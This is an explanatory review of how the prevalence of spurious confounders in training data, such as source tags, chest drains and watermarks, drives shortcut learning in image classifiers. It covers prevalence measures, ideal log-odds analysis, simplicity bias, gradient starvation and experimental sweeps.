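# How the prevalence of spurious confounders in training data shapes shortcut learning in image classifiers

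## What are confounders and shortcuts, and what does "prevalence" measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "horse", "tumour" or "collapsed lung". Developers usually build one by collecting labelled pictures and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules. The resulting program can rely on anything in the pictures that helps it match the labels, including features unrelated to what the labels mean. Researchers call reliance on these unrelated features shortcut learning, and its extent depends heavily on what the training pictures contain.

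*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, which is a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty kinds of object. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that summarises small patches of local texture and applies a linear rule to the summary. It did well on horses, but about one horse picture in five carried a photographer's source tag near the bottom edge, and the classifier had learned to use the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognising a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Such a model is known as a Clever Hans predictor, after a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary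 movements of the person asking the question.

The classifier could do well on horses even though four pictures in five had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues noted, and there the classifier used the hurdles. A deep neural network on the same task kept its answer when the tag was removed. Its developers had first trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection, so the type of model may not be the only reason for the difference. The network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue border that preprocessing added to make the pictures square.

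### Confounders, core features and shortcuts

A core feature is the feature that makes the label correct, such as the horse in an image labeled "horse" or the collapsed lung in a radiograph labeled "pneumothorax" (air leaking into the space around a lung). A confounder is an image feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, such as the source tag or the chest drain that doctors insert to let the air out. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that uses a confounder and fails where the confounder no longer correlates with the label. A dataset can contain a confounder without every model trained on it learning a shortcut.

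Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in their survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, and add that the task determines which feature is the confounder. The lake in the background is a confounder when the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but it is the core feature when the task is to classify habitats, and the bird is then the confounder. They also separate correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection, as with the tag. Better sampling can remove only the second kind.

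*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is not about images, uses a stricter definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires that the spurious part add information about the target beyond what the core part provides in the training data, but not in deployment. This definition is precise, but it would exclude the horse tag, because once one knows whether a picture contains a horse, the tag adds no information, even in training. The classifier still used the tag because it is easier to detect than an animal whose shape and position vary between pictures. The looser definition is therefore more useful for images.

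This usage is also looser than the one in statistics, where a confounder is a common cause. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an unobserved variable that causally influences both an input feature and the target. By that definition the chest drain is not a confounder, because the collapsed lung leads to the drain. If a hospital treats more pneumonia than others and stamps its own marker on its films, a statistician would call the hospital the confounder, but many image-classification papers use the word for the visible feature, in this case the marker. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for the common cause.

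An image is aligned if its label and the confounder go together as they do in most of the training set, and misaligned otherwise. If drains usually appear with collapsed lungs, the aligned images are collapsed lungs with a drain and healthy lungs without one, while collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one are misaligned. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give every image a class label, a confounder label (present or absent) and a group label that combines the two. With two classes and one confounder, there are four groups, two aligned and two misaligned.

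### Four quantities under one name

Papers differ in what they mean by the "prevalence" of a confounder. A hypothetical dataset of 1,000 chest radiographs illustrates the differences. In it, 500 radiographs show a pneumothorax, 500 do not, and some in each class show a chest drain.

| | With drain | Without drain | Total | Share with drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (pneumothorax) | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
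| Negative | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |
| All | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Share positive | 89% | 18% | 50% | |

At least four numbers in this table could pass for the prevalence of drains:

- The confounded share of a class, which is 80% for the positives. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses "prevalence" this way, for the percentage of dog pictures that carry a coloured patch.
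- The share of the whole set that carries the confounder, which is 45%. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers, calls this the shortcut frequency.
- The share of confounded images that are positive, which is 400 out of 450, or 89%. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* calls this the purity ratio and varies it separately from the frequency.
- The bare count of confounded images, which is 450.

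Some papers report another figure, the share of all images that are aligned. Here that is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a "poisoning ratio" of 98% means that 98% of the training images are aligned and 2% are counterexamples, not that 98% of the images carry the confounder.

The strength of the link between drain and label needs a separate measure, and the odds ratio is a convenient one. The odds of having a drain are 400 to 100, or 4, among the positives and 50 to 450, or one ninth, among the negatives. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 36. An odds ratio of 1 means that drains are equally common in both classes and carry no information about the label. If the confounder appears in only one class, its purity is 100% and the odds ratio is infinite.

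These numbers can vary independently, so it matters which one a paper reports. Clark and colleagues made two training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, and on half of each in the second. Both sets have the same number and share (50%) of watermarked images, but the watermark strongly predicts the label in the first (an odds ratio of 16) and is unrelated to it in the second.

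Purity also depends on the number of negatives. If the hospital adds another 4,500 negative radiographs to the table, again with drains on 10% of them, the confounded share of the positives stays at 80% and the odds ratio stays at 36. But 500 negatives now have drains, compared with 400 positives, so purity falls from 89% to 44%, and a drain on its own no longer makes a pneumothorax more likely than not. Real screening data look more like this than like an even split.

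The horse pictures show why a single figure can mislead. Only about 20% of that class was confounded, but the tag was distinctive of horses, so its exclusivity was high. That was enough for the classifier to rely on the tag in the pictures that had it.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how much a model's output changes when only the confounder is added or removed. An insertion test measures this directly by adding the confounder to test images of another class, or removing it from images of its own class, and counting how many predictions change. The Ferrari example was an insertion test on one picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* tested a whole class by putting the patch from the dog pictures onto test pictures of ships and measuring how often the model still recognised a ship. It also tested dogs without the patch. Both directions are worth testing because adding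 a patch can push the output strongly towards "dog" even if removing it does little to push the output away.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, ran the test on a much larger scale. They took 998 ImageNet pictures, made copies with a random string of seven characters stamped on each, and fed both versions to 20 widely used networks. For every class output they computed the AUROC, here the probability that a random stamped picture gets a higher score than a random unstamped one. A value of 0.5 means the stamp makes no consistent difference, 1 means stamped pictures always score higher, and values below 0.5 mean the stamp lowers the score. Earlier work had tied Chinese characters to the class "carton". Bykov and colleagues found that these characters also raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", among others. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes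 were sensitive to them.

An insertion test measures sensitivity, and deciding whether that sensitivity is a fault takes judgement. In the same experiment, Latin letters raised the scores for "web site" and "book jacket", which is reasonable because web sites and book jackets have writing on them. Pasting something onto a picture also damages the picture. Clark and colleagues trained some models on cats and dogs without watermarks, and the models' AUROC for telling dogs from cats still fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures carried a watermark. None of that loss can be due to a shortcut, because the models had never seen the watermark in training. A sound insertion test therefore needs a comparison model trained on data without the confounder.

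Erasing a chest drain from a radiograph is harder than cropping out a tag. When editing is impractical, researchers can instead measure performance on misaligned images. A rule that predicts "pneumothorax" if there is a drain and "healthy" if there is not would have zero accuracy on these images. Its AUROC would also be zero, because it ranks every negative with a drain above every positive without one. Real classifiers use a mixture of features and so score higher than this rule, but an AUROC well below 0.5 on misaligned images is still strong evidence of a shortcut. A modest drop is harder to interpret, because a collapsed lung without a drain may also be a smaller collapse, which would be hard to detect even for a classifier that ignored drains.

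Worst-group accuracy, a stricter measure, is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of the 100 positives without drains but only 20 of the 50 negatives with drains. Its accuracy on misaligned images is 73%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. The worst group is often tiny, which makes this measure noisy. A test set of 100 radiographs in the proportions of the table would contain five negatives with drains, so a single image would change the result by 20 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made the measure unreliable for choosing between models or tuning their settings.

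### Why the usual test does not reveal a shortcut

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it, so the test images have the same mix of confounder and label as the training images. In the radiograph example, the drain rule scores 85% on such a test, because 85% of the images are aligned. A classifier that ignores drains and judges the lung itself correctly 80% of the time scores lower. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, the drain rule would fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the other classifier would stay at about 80%.

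The cat and dog experiment shows the same reversal with real networks. Clark and colleagues trained one group of models on a confounded mix of pictures and another on a balanced set. On test pictures with the confounded mix, the first group reached an AUROC of 0.92 and the second reached 0.89, so anyone choosing between them on that test would have picked the models with the shortcut. With the watermark on half of each class, the first group dropped to 0.79 and the second stayed at 0.89. The first group scored 0.86 with no watermarks at all, so its models had also learned a good deal about cats and dogs, and the shortcut did harm without replacing the core feature.

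The tag was also on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the test set. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), the earlier paper behind the case, reported an average precision (a ranking score on which 100% is perfect) on horses of 80.45% for the older Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network. Averaged over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector model was 12 points behind. In hindsight its near-tie on horses looks suspicious, but it was about level with the network on sofas too, and nobody could have found the tag from the scores.

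Lapuschkin and colleagues found this shortcut with a saliency map, a picture of how much each region of an input image contributes to the model's output. They used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score, say for "horse", and works backwards through the model, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Each pixel ends up with a share of the original score, and the shares, which add up to that score, are plotted in colour over the photograph as a heatmap. The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector model. Other attribution methods calculate the shares differently, and a map can highlight a watermark that the model does not use, so the stronger evidence in the horse case is that cutting out the tag and pasting it in changed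 the model's answers.

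## Why does the mix of training examples decide how much a classifier uses a confounder?

Ordinary training makes a classifier's predictions on the training images as accurate and confident as possible, so the classifier comes to use any real evidence about the label, including the chest drains in the radiograph example. The mix of training examples determines how much evidence a drain provides, and for an idealised classifier, simple algebra gives the exact amount. Real networks depart from this ideal, often by relying on the confounder more than the evidence justifies, and theorists have proposed several reasons why.

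### The best use of a confounder

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds that it is positive are the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its frequency among positives divided by its frequency among negatives. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions.

Let p1 be the confounded share of the positives and p0 the confounded share of the negatives. Assume also that the confounder is independent of the core evidence within each class, so that collapsed lungs with and without a drain otherwise look alike. The log-odds of a positive label are then the sum of three terms (with natural logarithms throughout):

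- the class prior, log(positives/negatives);
- the core evidence, which is the log of how much more common this appearance of the lung is among positives than among negatives;
- the confounder term, which is log(p1/p0) if the confounder is present and log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it is absent.

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 radiographs, p1 is 80% and p0 is 10%. A drain therefore adds log 8, or 2.08, to the log-odds of pneumothorax, and the absence of a drain adds log(0.2/0.9), or −1.50. The difference is 3.58, the log of the odds ratio of 36. If the lung gives no indication either way, the ideal classifier returns the shares in the earlier table, 89% positive with a drain and 18% without. For the classifier to get a collapsed lung without a drain right, the lung's appearance must be at least 4.5 times as likely in a patient with pneumothorax as in a healthy patient.

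The 4,500 extra negatives considered earlier lower the prior log-odds from 0 to −2.30 but don't change either drain term. Adding or removing a drain still changes the log-odds by 3.58, so reliance measured this way depends on the odds ratio, not the purity.

When a confounder appears in only one class, its presence affects an ideal classifier's prediction much more than its absence. If p0 is zero, log(p1/p0) is infinite for any p1 above zero, so the confounder's presence determines the predicted class even if just 1% of the positives carry it. Its absence contributes log(1 − p1), which is −0.01 when 1% of positives are confounded, −0.22 at 20%, −2.30 at 90% and −4.61 at 99%. The source tag on the horse pictures was close to the 20% case. For an ideal classifier, the presence of such a tag determines the prediction, while its absence only multiplies the odds of a horse by 0.8. A real network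 sees a limited number of images and cannot learn an infinite term, so experiments are needed to find how small p1 can be in practice for the network to still rely on the confounder.

Limited data also creates confounders by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the class and present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n positive examples is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 512 for ten positives. Among 10,000 such features, about 20 would have the same value in all ten. If such a feature is present in every positive, its absence looks like conclusive evidence against the class. Extra negatives help rule out these features, according to the paper, but they help less as class imbalance grows.

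The independence assumption is the weakest part of the derivation. A working drain re-inflates the lung, so positives with drains may show smaller collapses than positives without them. If so, the terms cannot simply be added, but the result still depends on p1 and p0 in the same general way.

### Weak and strong core evidence

The effect of the confounder term depends on how strong the core evidence is, so the same mix of training examples can be harmless in one task and very harmful in another. A worked example with invented data shows how large the difference can be.

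Suppose a single number x summarises the core evidence in an image. In each class, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d/2 for positives and −d/2 for negatives, so d measures how well the core feature separates the classes. The core evidence then adds d times x to the log-odds that the image is positive. Suppose also that a share p of the positives and 1 − p of the negatives carry the confounder. The confounder adds L to the log-odds when present and subtracts L when absent, where L = log(p/(1 − p)).

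A misaligned positive has no confounder, so its average score is d²/2 − L. A misaligned negative has the confounder, and its average score is −d²/2 + L. The difference between one of each therefore averages d² − 2L, with a standard deviation of d√2. The AUROC on misaligned images is the probability that this difference is above zero:

misaligned AUROC = Φ((d² − 2L)/(d√2))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For aligned images, the minus sign becomes a plus. The table gives the results for weak (d = 0.867) and strong (d = 3) core evidence.

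| Confounded share of positives (p) | Weak core: aligned AUROC | Weak core: misaligned AUROC | Strong core: aligned AUROC | Strong core: misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

A 60–40 mix is enough to push accuracy on misaligned images below chance when the core evidence is weak, but it takes a confounded share of about 99% when the core evidence is strong. Accuracy on these images crosses chance where L equals d²/2, so the highest safe confounded share depends on the dataset. Every classifier in the table is the best possible for its training mix, so poor training does not explain the failures on misaligned images.

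### Chest drains as a calibration problem

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built almost exactly this situation from real chest radiographs. They selected 2,307 training images from CheXpert, a large public collection, so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way. Its AUROC was 0.995 on aligned test images and 0.23 on misaligned ones.

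One proposed explanation is based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the images it scores at 0.7 are positive. Earlier theory showed that unconstrained training tends to produce calibration within each identifiable group as well as overall. In this training set, 75% of the images with a drain are positive, compared with 25% of those without. A classifier calibrated within both groups must therefore score images higher on average when it detects a drain. On a test set where drains and disease are unrelated, its scores are too high for images with drains and too low for the rest.

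The proposed remedy is to remove that difference after training. If r is the classifier's score, π the share of positives in the image's group during training and π\* a reference share common to both groups, the corrected score is

r′ = (π\*/π)·r / [(π\*/π)·r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π))·(1 − r)]

In log-odds, this correction subtracts log(π/(1 − π)) from the score and adds the same expression for π\*. The subtracted term is the class prior plus the confounder term of the ideal classifier. With π\* at 50%, the correction subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds of every image with a drain and adds 1.10 to the log-odds of every image without one. A score of 0.90 on an image with a drain becomes 0.75, and a score of 0.25 on an image without one becomes 0.50. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible calibration curve to each group's validation images, weighting the images so that the two classes counted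 equally.

After recalibration, the DenseNet's AUROC was 0.73 on both aligned and misaligned images. Nobody had retrained the network, so it must already have contained usable information about the lungs. Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut damages the final classification step more than the features it uses. An established alternative, retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set, did less well. It raised the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs from the original network's 0.37 to 0.56, while recalibration raised it to 0.73.

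The weak-core column of the table uses d = 0.867 because that value gives an AUROC of 0.73 without the confounder. At a share of 75%, the ideal classifier in that column has an AUROC of 0.99 on aligned images and 0.12 on misaligned ones, and the DenseNet scored 0.995 and 0.23. The test set had 100 images, 25 in each of the four groups, so the standard error on the misaligned figure is roughly 0.07 and the gap may be noise. On these numbers, the DenseNet relied on drains no more than an ideal classifier that got equally little information from the lungs.

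That doesn't explain why the reading was so poor. Kina and Petersen also trained small classifiers on top of MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, two large encoders pretrained on medical images, and kept the encoders' weights fixed. After recalibration, misaligned AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 with MedSigLIP and from 0.64 to 0.89 with MedImageInsight, so better evidence was available in the same radiographs. Aligned AUROC fell to 0.76 and 0.73, below the misaligned figures, which suggests that recalibration overcorrected. On a second dataset, SIIM-ACR, the DenseNet's misaligned AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

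The method requires knowing whether each new patient's image shows a drain, because images with and without drains need different corrections. For CheXpert, Kina and Petersen labelled drains with their own classifier and kept only the images in the top and bottom tenth of its scores, so drains were either clearly visible or clearly absent. Results may differ for faint or partly hidden drains. The correction also discards evidence that is useful wherever drains and disease still occur together, so the uncorrected classifier would rank patients better in a hospital with the same mix as the training data.

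### Simple features win

The ideal calculation implies that the best classifier ignores the confounder when the core feature alone determines the label. A person, for example, can recognise nearly every horse in a photograph without a source tag. Yet many networks rely on backgrounds, tags and borders in tasks like this, so the explanation must lie in how training arrives at a classifier.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made an early case that networks rely on the simplest predictive features in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained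 networks' accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images, but didn't change when they shuffled the photographs.

When no training image is misaligned, an ideal classifier has no reason to favour one half of the image over the other. Networks might therefore have chosen the simpler half only because both halves predicted the label equally well. A second experiment is evidence against this explanation. Networks trained on synthetic data still relied on the simplest feature alone, even though it could reach at most 95% accuracy and the more complex features could reach 100%. Training groups of networks together, or training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not solve the problem.

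A confounder that is harder to learn than the core feature can be harmless, even when it matches the label in every training image. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to tell coats from dresses in small greyscale pictures. Each picture sat below a second image whose class always corresponded to the label. When the second image was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, the network scored 99% with that image blanked out. When it was a handwritten digit, the network scored 51%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data was above 99% in both cases.

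Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers it takes for a network's internal representation to reach a stable answer. Digits were the easiest (2.2), followed by clothes (3.9) and photographs (6.8). This difficulty depends on the network as well as the picture, so a confounder may be harmless for one architecture but not for another.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, compared neural networks with a statistically ideal classifier. They separated a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 on images of birds against land or water, keeping the bird 99% predictive while gradually making the background more predictive. The network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background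 fell sharply, while the ideal classifier's accuracy barely changed because the bird was still an almost perfect predictor. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the gap between the two, which fits the idea that the background was easier to extract.

Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models were nearly unbiased in this respect, but that adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to create a bias. In their theory for wide networks, the feature with more influence is the one with the larger product of availability and distance between the class averages on that feature. A sufficiently available confounder can therefore have more influence than a more predictive core feature. The proof relies on several approximations, and the predicted difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of influence, so the proof is better evidence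 for the direction of the effect than for its size.

A shortcut's availability partly depends on the training mix. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the label and found that a stronger correlation made the shortcut more available. (The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, is a mathematical approximation to the training of very wide networks.) A higher share of confounded examples may therefore increase a classifier's reliance on the confounder both by making it better evidence for the label and by making it easier to extract.

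### Aligned images stop contributing

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to reduce the error. Under cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, an image's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no effect. If the network learns the confounder first, it classifies most of the aligned images this way, so they contribute little to learning the core feature.

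*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It analysed a class in which every image has one feature and only some images have a second. The network learned the rarer feature more slowly because learning the common one had already removed most of the error. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that, in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

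The same paper gives a small demonstration with points on a plane. When the two classes curved around each other, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, made the network use only one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the standard regularisation methods did not make it use both again, but a penalty on large output scores did, apparently by keeping the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanished.

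A short calculation shows how starvation depends on the training mix. Suppose 90% of the images are aligned and the network has learned the best rule based on the confounder alone, which gives the right label 90% probability on aligned images and 10% on misaligned ones. Each aligned image then pulls with weight 0.1 and each misaligned image with weight 0.9. The average pull towards the core feature is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is 36% of its value of 0.5 at the start of training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the aligned share. With 99% aligned, the factor is 4%. The misaligned images supply half of the remaining pull however rare they are, which helps to explain why adding a few can make a large difference.

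In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) mathematically analyzed the whole course of training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which works on small random batches of data. They did not replace the network with a linear approximation. In their setting, the core feature is whether two inputs have the same sign. It determines the label perfectly, but neither input is informative alone. An ideal classifier would ignore the third input, although it agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases.

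The network learned the third input first and exponentially fast. If the misaligned share is small enough, the network's accuracy then tends to 100% on aligned cases and to zero on misaligned ones, even if training lasts long enough that the network would have learned the core feature had there been no confounder. The proof requires the misaligned share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron. In the simulations, the network eventually learned the core feature too when the misaligned share was large enough, but it kept the confounder in a separate set of neurons.

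In the one-neuron analysis, the confounder's contribution settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ now stands for the share of misaligned images. This is the log-odds an ideal classifier would assign given only the confounder. The core feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when 10% of the images are misaligned and 0.09 when 1% are. How much a trained network relies on the confounder therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

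### Exceptions are few and easy to memorise

Simplicity cannot fully explain why classifiers use confounders. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks that give a classifier no obvious reason to use the confounder. The core feature is perfectly predictive and easy to use, the confounder is imperfect, and the two are independent within each class. Linear classifiers still relied on the confounder, for two separate reasons.

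One reason, called statistical skew, is that the confounder matches the label in more training images than it contradicts. At the start of training, all images affect the update about equally, so the first update changes the confounder's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of images in which the confounder matches the label. Later updates could undo this, but they get smaller as the errors shrink. The confounder's influence relative to the core feature then shrinks only as fast as 1/log t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The upper bound on that influence is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), the same expression as in the ideal calculation, although here the ideal value is zero.

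To isolate the effect of the mix, Nagarajan and colleagues made a training set in which every picture appeared twice, once with a confounder aligned with its label and once with a misaligned one. They then made a second set by copying the aligned pictures until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the confounder even though it contained no new pictures, so the number of aligned copies alone had an effect.

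The other reason is geometric skew. A classifier needs larger weights to separate many varied images than a few, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. Using the confounder for the aligned majority and the core feature for the few exceptions takes smaller weights overall than using the core feature for every image. Nagarajan and colleagues divide the weight size needed to fit only the misaligned images from the core feature by the size needed to fit all the images, and use this ratio to bound the confounder's weight. On a scale where 1 is enough to classify the majority, the confounder's weight is at least 0.6 when the ratio is 0.04 and at most 0.11 when the ratio is 0.9.

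One of their examples had no visible confounder. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, in the same proportions for both classes. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture was green. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. A feature that looks balanced across the classes can therefore still reduce accuracy.

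*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar explanation based on the size of the network. A network with enough parameters can fit every training image by memorising each exception to its rule individually. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution with the fewest images to memorise. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 radiographs, the drain rule leaves 150 exceptions, while a rule based on the lung that is right 80% of the time leaves 200, so training would favour the drain rule. If only 75% of the images were aligned, the drain rule would leave 250 exceptions and training would favour the lung rule.

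Their experiments fit this account. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, and gave the rare groups extra weight in training. Worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for the widest ones, even though these fit the training set perfectly. In simulations, extra parameters hurt when 90% of the images were aligned and helped when the groups were equal in size. Discarding images until all four groups were the same size reduced a large network's worst-group error on CelebA to 15.1%, using only 3.4% of the data. Extra weight had failed for large networks because an image has little further influence once the network has memorised it, whereas removing aligned images changes how many exceptions each rule leaves. Without extra weight, worst-group error was high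 at every size, so using a small network does not prevent the problem by itself.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) also examines the tendency towards small weights, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With no penalty and more images than features, the model on average does not rely on the confounder. Adding a penalty makes the model rely on it, because spreading the weight over two correlated features keeps the total smaller. The penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data falls in a range where reliance is still rising, so tuning on such data will choose a model that relies somewhat on the confounder. The paper also shows that extra parameters in a simple nonlinear model act like an additional penalty.

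Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger regularisation improved worst-group error in large networks that gave rare groups extra weight. In the earlier regression, the core feature explains the label apart from noise and the model has too few parameters to memorise the data, so a penalty only interferes with a solution that was already correct. In the large networks, a penalty limits memorisation, so the rule that leaves many exceptions has a higher training loss. Regularisation therefore increases or reduces reliance on the confounder depending on whether the network could otherwise have memorised the misaligned images.

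## How does reliance change as the confounded share rises from none to all?

Several research groups have trained the same network repeatedly, changing only how often the confounder appears with the label. Their results seem to conflict. Some found an effect at the smallest change in that frequency, while others found almost none until the frequency was extreme. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in whether the confounder also appears in other classes and whether the test adds or removes it.

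### A patch that only dogs carry

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports the most detailed sweep of one class's confounded share. Bacha and George used the dog, ship and automobile classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They put a coloured square in the lower-right corner of some of the dog training pictures and left the other two classes unchanged. They trained the same small convolutional network from scratch at each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%, then tested each network on dogs without the square and ships with it.

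As the share of training dogs with the patch rose, the networks soon began to misclassify patched ships as dogs, but they kept recognising unpatched dogs until nearly every training dog had the patch.

The log-odds rule explains the difference, since only dogs carry the patch in training. The rule's term for the patch's presence is infinite, which assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a feature never seen on a ship might still appear on one, so a common correction adds half an image to every count. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the experiment used all of them, the corrected terms are as follows.

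| Dogs with the patch | Effect of a patch on the log-odds of dog over ship | Effect of no patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (50 pictures) | +4.6 | −0.01 |
| 5% (250) | +6.2 | −0.05 |
| 50% (2,500) | +8.5 | −0.69 |
| 95% (4,750) | +9.2 | −3.0 |
| 100% (5,000) | +9.2 | −9.2 |

At a confounded share of 5%, the patch already has two thirds of the effect it has at 100%. The absence of the patch has a negligible effect at 5%, and two thirds of its full effect appears only between 95% and 100%. At 5%, a patched ship would have to look about 500 times more typical of ships than of dogs to be classified as a ship. At 95%, an unpatched dog has to look only 20 times more typical of dogs than of ships to be classified as a dog, and a dog in a clear photograph easily does.

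The patch helps a real network less than the table suggests, because the network can already recognise many of the 250 patched dogs without it, and those pictures then contribute little to training. This probably explains why accuracy on patched ships declined over a range of shares instead of collapsing at the first step.

Bacha and George ran another experiment that fits the bottom row of the table. They put a red square on the sheep pictures in a sheep-or-cow task and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The network then frequently misclassified sheep as cows in unaltered test pictures.

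They also traced the errors on patched ships back to the training set. Their method finds the training pictures that push the network hardest away from the answer "ship" and scores each pixel by its contribution to that push. At each share, they took five patched ships and the ten most harmful training pictures for each. They kept the top-scoring 10% of pixels and measured what proportion fell inside the patch. This proportion rose with the share, as reliance did. The match may look closer than it is, because at a low share fewer of the ten pictures are likely to contain a patch.

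### A confounder that appears in both classes

Confounders in real datasets are rarely confined to one class. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues studied mild imbalances by putting a coloured square near the edge of every training picture in two-class tasks. At a "training bias" of 70, 70% of one class had a blue square and 30% a red one, and the other class had the reverse. They tested eight levels from 52 to 80, with ten training runs at each. Nine of the tasks, such as telling constructions from insects, used ImageNet pictures, with 2,400 for training in each task. Another was to tell melanoma from benign lesions in HAM10000, a collection of magnified skin photographs.

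They found no range at the low end where the confounder was harmless. On a logit scale, which stretches out scores near 0 and 1, performance rose linearly when the test squares followed the training scheme and fell linearly when the same colours were paired with the classes differently. Both lines already sloped between 52 and 60.

An ideal classifier would behave in much the same way, so the networks did not need any special weakness for shortcuts to produce these results. In the earlier worked example with weak and strong core evidence, the misaligned AUROC falls in a straight line, on a stretched scale, as the confounder's log-odds L rises. L itself rises almost in a straight line over this range, from 0.08 at 52% to 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70% and 1.39 at 80%.

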